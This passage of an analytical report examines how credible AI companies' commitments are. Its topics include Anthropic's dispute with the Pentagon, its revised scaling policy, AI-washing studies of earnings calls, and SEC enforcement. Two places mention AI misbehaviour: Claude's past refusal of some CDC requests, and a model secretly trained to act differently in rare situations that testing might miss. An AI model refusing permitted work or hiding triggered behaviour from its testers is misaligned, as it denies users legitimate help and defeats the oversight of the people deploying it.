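| The risk that the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
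| Does the vendor's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The court set the designation aside as unconstitutional retaliation | The court upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The California court blocked the government's measures in March, so the broadest ban lasted about a month. But in April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation, which remains in force.

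On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By November 20 the court had not decided whether to grant the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

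### Is a vendor's influence a security risk?

The president called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", but the department made a more serious argument. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a memo that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation, though Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection.

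A commander needs to know that software will work even if someone at the vendor disapproves of the mission. Claude sometimes refuses requests. In 2025, its commercial version rejected some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

Two of the three appeals judges accepted the department's reasoning, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had told them it has no back door or remote kill switch. They answered that the company still shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using an old version forever.

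The California court had instead stressed that once the department installs a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

The two accounts are compatible. Testing will usually expose a model that refuses ordinary requests, but could miss one trained to behave differently in rare situations. But any AI developer could train a model that way, including the ones the department kept. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than other models whose workings are opaque. Its argument supports testing models thoroughly and using several vendors more than it supports singling out a vendor that wrote its limits into its contract.

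Thayer (2026) works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position in the case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a vendor the military depends on creates uncertainty by keeping control over lawful uses. Anthropic could answer that this is why it offered to help the department switch. The lawsuits are about the penalties the department added, not its right to choose another supplier, which nobody disputes.

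Those penalties also affect what other companies will say. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In the earlier pledge example, a penalty of 150 was so high that even employers who meant to keep their staff would not sign. A supply-chain designation could similarly deter vendors from insisting on limits they believe in. If insisting on a limit can cost a vendor billions of dollars, vendors will sign the same terms whether or not they care about the limit, and the public won't be able to tell which ones do.

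### What the refusal cost, and what it brought in

The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

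Anthropic made these estimates while trying to show a court how badly the government had hurt it, and it assumed that the broad ban would stand. The losses since then are harder to measure. In June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

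Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" from these events (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warned that customers might delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protections, and that the dispute could damage its reputation even if it wins in court (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so these warnings don't show that customers have left.

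The prospectus also covers the Commerce Department's June restrictions on exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. If the earlier dispute made officials more willing to act, the refusal cost Anthropic much more than the canceled contracts, but the company has not shown a connection.

Even so, the confirmed losses are small for a company of this size. In a November 2 filing, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The Pentagon agreement was worth an average of at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of the latest quarter's revenue.

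The dispute also brought Anthropic customers and goodwill. On the weekend after the ban, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, while some ChatGPT users said they were leaving over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which may help it recruit from both. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and at $965 billion in its next funding round (GovCon Wire, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO*, 2026). But revenue was already growing very quickly before the dispute, so neither the valuation nor the third-quarter figures show that the refusal helped the business.

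### Sincerity, marketing or miscalculation

A company's motives depend on what it expected to gain and lose when it decided, and Hegseth had already made his threat by February 26. Suppose a company with no real objection to the Pentagon's terms expected that refusing would gain it $500 million in goodwill and lose it a $200 million contract. If a designation would cost it another $3 billion, it would refuse only if it put the chance of a designation below 10%, since a 10% chance of losing $3 billion would cancel the $300 million it would otherwise gain.

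Marketing alone is therefore a poor explanation, unless Anthropic thought Hegseth was probably bluffing. It had some reason to think so, because Hegseth had threatened to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it, and his department was still exchanging draft contracts with Amodei. But much of the publicity came from the punishment, so a company that expected Hegseth to back down would also have expected less goodwill.

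Anthropic may have misjudged the government in a narrower way. Amodei's offer to help with the switch suggests he expected, at worst, to lose a customer. The department instead turned to a law that the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, calls rarely used. But miscalculation can't explain why Anthropic has held its position since March, when it knew the consequences.

Holding out since then would be strong evidence of Anthropic's sincerity if giving in would have ended the punishment, but that is uncertain. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. But the government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said, which implies that signing would not have removed the risk. The February refusal is better evidence because Hegseth was then offering to drop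 the threat if the company signed.

Anthropic most plausibly had a real limit, underestimated the reaction and benefited from the publicity. Of these, only having a real limit implies that it gave up something it could have kept.

The limits are narrow. Under the terms in force in January 2026, the military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence. The ban on surveillance protects only Americans. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons depends on how reliable Claude is now, so Anthropic could drop that limit without contradicting itself when its models improve.

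Anthropic also can't see how the department uses Claude or technically block a forbidden use. Its refusal is therefore good evidence of what it will sign, but does not guarantee that the military never uses Claude in these ways.

### What rival labs accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the ban on Anthropic, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted an "all lawful use" standard earlier that week.

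OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company also opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use its software for all lawful purposes. It barred the software from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes department policy, so it can relax that limit without asking OpenAI. After several days of criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

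In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". His company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the department's business. OpenAI says it kept control of its own safety software and would involve security-cleared staff, which could prevent more misuse than a clause that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. That argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't inspect classified work to check it.

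In public, the two companies said nearly the same thing about limits on surveillance and weapons. The difference between them became clear only when the Pentagon asked both to sign an agreement. Their responses show how much each company was willing to give up for those limits, but not whose arrangement better protects the public.

### The delayed release of Claude

Before 2026, Anthropic had a reputation for giving up business for its principles, partly because of CSET's 2023 brief on costly signals. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it off the market and used it for safety research, saying it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023.

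CSET counted the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited. CSET also praised the delay as a sign of restraint and contrasted Anthropic's patience with the rush that followed ChatGPT.

Helen Toner, who coauthored the brief, sat on OpenAI's board, and The New York Times reported that Altman had complained to her about the comparison. Within weeks of the complaint, in November 2023, the board fired Altman. He returned five days later, and Toner left the board.

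The delay is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody knew in 2022 how popular chatbots would be, so Anthropic can't have known how much it was giving up. A young company also had ordinary reasons to wait, such as little capacity to serve the public. Waiting only until a rival had released something similar was consistent with Anthropic's stated aim, but it limited the cost to less than a year's sales.

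In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on investor documents in which Anthropic said it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. The company thought developers with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for others to catch. It has since competed with OpenAI and Google to release the most capable models.

Anthropic may have been sincere in 2022 and changed its mind later. Patell and Guest (2026) call this the "type shift" problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how countries can convince rivals that they will not abuse powerful AI. In standard signaling models, the sender's aims stay fixed. But governments get new leaders, and leaders can change their minds, so a signal that is accurate today may mislead later. Companies can change too, and Anthropic's rivals gave it a strong reason to do so.

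### The safety promise that Anthropic rewrote

On February 24, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle the dangers of more powerful models. The original policy, from September 2023, defined levels of danger and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic's models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up.

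That promise affected Anthropic's conduct in May 2025, when the company put stricter protections on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. But the policy had exceptions from the start, including one for an emergency in which a reckless rival was close to causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's board could also amend the policy.

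In the 2026 version, Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fall short. It separates the measures it will take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt together. It would consider delaying development if it were leading the race and judged the risk of catastrophe significant. It also promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, and to have outsiders review some of the reports.

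Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors kept going. The company also gave practical reasons: tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, the federal government had shown little interest in regulation, and no single company could meet the strictest security requirements without help.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen an early draft and welcomed its emphasis on openness. But he told Time that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm. Other critics objected that a promise to stop is most valuable under competitive pressure, which is when Anthropic withdrew it. The company could answer that a rule it would not follow was worse than an honest statement of its plans. That is a fair defense of the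 revision, but by making it the company would concede that people had been wrong to rely on the original.

Kaplan's argument that a sacrifice is pointless when rivals carry on fits the Pentagon dispute badly. OpenAI took over within hours, so Anthropic's refusal did little to stop the military from getting AI on the terms it wanted, and by Kaplan's reasoning Anthropic could have signed. The two decisions could be reconciled if Anthropic refused because it didn't want to take part in certain acts itself, whoever else did, but saw the pause as a way to reduce the world's risk, which made sense only if it worked.

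Cost is a simpler explanation for why Anthropic kept its two military limits but withdrew its promise to pause training. The limits put one group of customers at risk, and perhaps several billion dollars if the government carried out its threat. In a long pause, Anthropic could lose its place among the leading developers, and with it most of its value. Patell and Guest describe a related "power shift" problem, in which a penalty that seems large when someone makes a promise looks small once breaking the promise becomes much more profitable. Anthropic had little revenue to lose when it promised to pause. By 2026, keeping the promise could have cost it hundreds of billions of dollars in value, while the penalty for withdrawing it was still some bad publicity.

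Losing business to keep one commitment is therefore weak evidence that a company will keep a more expensive one. Customers could learn something from Anthropic's stand against Hegseth about how the company handles surveillance and weapons contracts, but little about whether it would stop training a dangerous model.

Some of the new promises are easier to check than the old one. Anthropic said it would publish its risk reports every three to six months, so anyone can see whether they appear. But it can publish a report that describes a serious risk and still continue training the model.

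## Earnings calls: how investors read companies' AI claims

Investors can compare thousands of companies, whereas Anthropic's customers have only a few of its decisions to judge it by. Investors also hear new claims every three months on earnings calls, where executives present the latest results and take questions from analysts. By 2025, more than 40% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, discussed AI on these calls, and about 90% of large US companies mentioned it in their annual reports, according to Polek's *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* (2026). When nearly every company mentions AI, investors learn almost nothing from the mention and have to look at what a company does.

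### Measuring talk and walk

Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what executives said about AI with how many AI staff their companies employed. The study covers 721 US public companies from 2016 to mid-2024, a total of 20,135 company-quarters. Li left out technology companies, because they sell AI, and kept only companies that had mentioned AI on at least one call.

To measure "AI talk", Li used only the executives' prepared remarks. For each year, a program that learns which words occur in similar contexts picked the 100 terms closest in use to "AI". ChatGPT then answered eight questions about each passage that contained one. Li kept a passage only if it described current, in-house AI investment that required staff with AI skills. The score is:

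talk = 100 × (each term's similarity to "AI" × the times it occurs, added up) ÷ total words

A 5,000-word call in which an executive uses three such terms, each with a similarity of 0.8, scores 0.048. That is about the 95th percentile, because at least three-quarters of company-quarters scored zero. Li reports effects per standard deviation. For talk, one standard deviation is 0.051, or only about three terms on a call of that length.

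"AI walk" is the share of a company's positions whose descriptions contain one of that year's AI terms, based on résumé data from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. The average was 0.39%, or 39 people in a company of 10,000. For a company of that size, the median was about four people and the standard deviation was 123.

### Talk did not predict hiring

Companies that talked more about AI also employed more AI staff later, partly because large, wealthy companies do more of both. So Li also compared each company with its own average. Talking about AI more than usual in the previous eight quarters did not predict hiring more AI staff than usual. The largest of the eight estimates amounts to one extra AI position for every 17,000 employees, and even that could be chance. Before 2019, however, extra talk did predict extra hiring.

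The study's filter keeps statements about current AI work, which weakens this result. An honest company that described a team it already had would score high on talk without any need to enlarge the team. Li's later conference poster, also titled *AI Washing*, largely avoids this problem by counting only plans for future in-house AI, and talk still did not predict AI staffing. The poster also counts 246 cases between 2016 and mid-2022 in which a company talked about such plans and then hired no AI staff for two years.

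A one-standard-deviation increase in AI staffing predicted roughly 25% more AI patents in the next quarter, while the same increase in talk about AI predicted about 3% fewer.

### How share prices and funds responded

The table shows how far a company's shares beat the market, using the estimates that include Li's full set of controls:

| One standard deviation more of | Three days around the call | 180 days | 270 days | 360 days |
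|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | +0.25% | +0.9% | +1.5% | +1.4% |
| Talk, with no AI staff in the following year | +0.1% | 0% | −0.6% | −1.2% |
| AI staff | No clear effect | +5.4% | +24% | +25% |

In the summary, Li attributes better returns over the following 180 trading days only to AI staff. But the estimates show that talk about AI was also associated with slightly higher returns over that period, and that the effect of AI staff was only weakly significant. The large gains and the clear penalty for unsupported talk came later.

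A gain of 24% is too large to come from hiring alone. Companies that hired AI staff were probably also doing well for other reasons, and investors in those years were eager for anything connected with AI. The poster, which defines talk differently, estimates a 12-month gain of 9.3% associated with AI staff, and finds that the early gain from talk became a loss of 1.9% within a year. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a separate conference paper that also uses earnings calls, found that AI washing kept shares overvalued for about three quarters. The direction of these results is therefore more reliable than their size.

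Investors' first reactions can be much larger than 0.25%. Dhanorkar, who studies corporate sustainability, notes that shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced vague plans in April 2026 to move into AI.

Executives benefit directly when shares rise. If a chief executive's wealth grows by $2 million for each 1% rise in the share price, three AI phrases on a call are worth about $500,000 to that person, at least on paper. Li compared companies whose chief executives had the most wealth tied to the share price with those whose chief executives had the least. After ChatGPT's release, AI talk in the first group rose by about 0.9 standard deviations relative to the second, while the share of AI staff barely changed. According to the poster, companies also talked much more about AI on calls held within a week of selling new shares, and the share price gain from that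 talk was about seven times as large as usual.

Specialist investors were harder to impress with talk about AI. Li identified 98 funds that invest in AI companies, and on average fewer than one of them held a given company's shares. One standard deviation more AI talk on earnings calls was associated with 0.05 more of these funds as shareholders, while one standard deviation more AI staff was associated with 0.28 more. The gain from talk disappeared if the company had no AI staff over the following year.

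Li concludes that AI funds are more discerning than funds in general. But across all funds, a lack of AI staff also removed most of the gain from talking about AI, although that estimate is less certain. The funds also could not have known whom a company would hire over the next year. They may have looked at the staff it already had, or avoided companies without AI staff for other reasons.

### What carries over to reassurances

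The claims Li studied are boasts to investors about spending, not assistance claims. In both cases, though, the speaker benefits immediately from being believed, and the evidence comes months later.

The correction that Li found in share prices gives no reason to expect that markets will punish broken reassurances. Investors who buy shares because of an empty boast lose money, so they have a reason to check the claim, and they sell when the staff never appear. But when a company breaks a promise to its workers by cutting jobs, its shareholders may gain.

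Li's method is more useful here than the results. The same job records could show whether companies that said AI would assist their customer service staff employed fewer of those staff two years later than similar companies that said nothing. The test would have the same limits as Li's. Résumés contain only what people choose to write. A company that buys its AI from a vendor may use it well and employ almost no AI specialists. A correlation between what executives said and later staffing doesn't show what they intended.

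### Chinese companies and climate pledges

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, made a similar comparison for about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China, using 45,128 company-quarters from 2018 to mid-2025. They scored companies by counting AI terms in reports and investor presentations, then adjusted the score using a model that reads images to judge the slides. A chart of measured accuracy left the score almost unchanged, while a generic picture beside grand claims could nearly double it.

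As in the US, talk about AI did not predict later investment once Wen and Guo compared each company with its own average. At companies that had trouble raising money, more talk went with slightly less investment. Long-term investors reduced their holdings in companies that talked a lot and invested little, while short-term investors bought more. For each standard deviation of talk, shares rose by about 1.3% in the week around an announcement. Over 180 days, shares in the companies that invested little fell by about 7%.

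Their measure of investment is weaker than Li's because little of it is specific to AI. It combines the share of patents that protect full inventions, spending on software and similar assets, and the share of pay that goes to research staff. The 7% loss may partly reflect poor performance by companies that do little research of any kind. Companies now overstating AI had also talked about blockchain and the metaverse more than their industry did during earlier waves of enthusiasm, with no sign that they followed through. This finding is more useful because investors can check a company's past claims for free.

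Bingler, Kraus and colleagues used a language model to classify the climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports, from 1,543 large companies, as specific or non-specific. Their "cheap talk index" is the share that are non-specific. "We support the transition to clean energy" raises the index, while "we will cut emissions by 30% by 2030" lowers it. The index rose by almost 80% between 2010 and 2020.

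Companies that backed a voluntary disclosure framework, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, had more vague commitments. In the later study of 200 European companies, supporters of such a framework likewise had a wider gap between disclosure and emissions. Companies that a group of large investors had chosen to pressure directly became more specific. Those companies are mostly big polluters that regulators and journalists also watch, so investor pressure may not be the only cause.

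*How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions* links vaguer climate disclosures to faster growth in emissions and more negative news coverage. For AI, this is a reason to give a company little credit for signing a voluntary pledge and more for answering an investor who asks for a number.

### Why investors can tell and the public mostly can't

Investors are sometimes slow to see through a claim, but they have better data than the public and more reason to pay for it. A fund with $500 million in a company would save $6 million by avoiding a 1.2% loss, so it can afford $100,000 for job records. If 5,000 employees would each gain $100 from knowing whether their employer's reassurance is true, the information is worth $500,000 to them together. None would buy it alone, but a union could buy it for all of them.

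Investors also deal with the same companies repeatedly. They can compare this quarter's remarks with last year's, question the executives, and sell within seconds if they dislike the answer. A patient who doubts an insurer's promise about clinicians usually has to wait for the next enrollment period to switch plans, and an employee who doubts an employer's promise has to find another job.

Having money at stake is not enough to help people judge a claim if they lack data and experience. Romero (2026) reports in *Fake signals, frozen accounts* that US regulators sued in the autumn of 2026 over a fake AI trading platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 people. With an average of about $40,000 each at stake, the victims had a strong reason to be careful, but they believed they were dealing with advisers from well-known financial companies.

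### How people use partial information about AI products

Disclosure rules could give the public some of the data that investors buy. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how much such disclosure helps. They recruited 330 people online to judge skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews over 30 rounds. In each round, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

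Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was low for most bad systems but high for a third of them, as if those systems did well on tests but badly in real use. The last group also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which identified every bad one.

People who saw only the accuracy score used AI about as often as people who saw nothing, but they chose better systems. When three of the ten systems were bad, they gave about 1.2 more correct answers in ten. When six were bad, the gain was 0.8. When nine were bad, it was too small to distinguish from chance. The arithmetic explains why:

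| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system with a high score is good | How often such a system is right, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 81% |
| 6 | 67% | 65% |
| 9 | 25% | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time unaided, so in the worst market people would do better to ignore even the systems with high scores. Many still used them. Nobody had told them how many systems were bad, and their guesses barely improved with experience.

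Full information helped much more, leading to about three more correct answers out of every ten when nine systems were bad. But participants used AI for only 58% of decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. The stakes were about ten cents an answer, so people may behave differently when choosing a medical tool.

The experiment also showed participants a true score for every system, whereas vendors choose which test results to publish. If a company with a bad product can find one flattering test, its buyers are like the participants who saw only the accuracy score, and how useful that score is depends on how many bad products are on the market.

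### What a false AI claim costs under securities law

US securities law makes it illegal to mislead investors about something that matters to their decisions. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is applying its established fraud theories to AI rather than writing new law.

The first cases came in March 2024. PLANADVISER reports that Delphia, an investment adviser, paid $225,000 for saying over four years that it used AI in its recommendations. It had collected data for the purpose but never used it that way. A second adviser, Global Predictions, settled at the same time, and the two paid $400,000 in total. According to StoneTurn, a consultancy, the SEC brought its first such case against a public company in January 2025, alleging that Presto Automation had overstated what its voice software could do.

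Later cases also involved executives. The advertising company Kubient told investors that its AI prevented far more fraud than competing products, although it had analyzed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors brought cases against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, according to Quinn Emanuel. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes its August 26, 2026 settlement with the start-up GenesisAI and its founder over alleged false statements about revenue, valuation and customer demand, which would be illegal in any industry.

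Prison may deter an executive more than a fine does. The company pays the fine, so the cost falls on its shareholders, who are often the people it misled, while the executive keeps the gain from a higher share price. The SEC (2026) says it charged at least one individual in two-thirds of the cases it brought in the year to September 2026, excluding follow-up proceedings.

The chance that a company will face an SEC case of any kind may be falling, however. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The firm, which advises SEC-regulated companies, expects the agency to become more active. In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief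 Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that SEC staff have looked for a "reasonable basis" behind claims about AI's prospects since 2024, though their guidance is not a rule.

Shareholders can also sue. *AI-Washing Liability* (Sneider, 2026) cites a Stanford count of 53 AI-related class actions by mid-2025 and puts the median settlement at $11.5 million. If a company sells $500 million of new shares after its executives raise their AI talk by one standard deviation, the poster's figures imply a price about 1.4% higher, or an extra $7 million. Even if the talk is false, that gain exceeds the expected settlement unless the company's chance of paying it is above about 61%.

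Most AI talk is also too vague to be false. Courts usually treat general optimism, such as "AI is transforming our business", as puffery that no sensible investor relies on. A 1995 law gives forecasts much protection from private lawsuits if the company labels them as forecasts and warns of specific risks. Accenture therefore took less legal risk by forecasting that its headcount would rise than it would have by misstating its current headcount. Specific statements carry the most risk, especially those about the present, such as "our software handles half of customer calls". The same is true under consumer protection law.

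Workers benefit from this only incidentally. If a company tells investors that AI made 2,000 jobs unnecessary when the reason was weak sales, it may have misled them about its business, so securities law gives it a reason to be honest that New York's layoff form does not. But if it tells investors that AI will assist its staff while already planning to dismiss a third of them, shareholders who sue must generally show that they lost money when the truth came out. If the share price rises on the news of the layoffs, those who kept their shares have no loss to claim. The dismissed employees have no claim under securities law unless they traded the shares.
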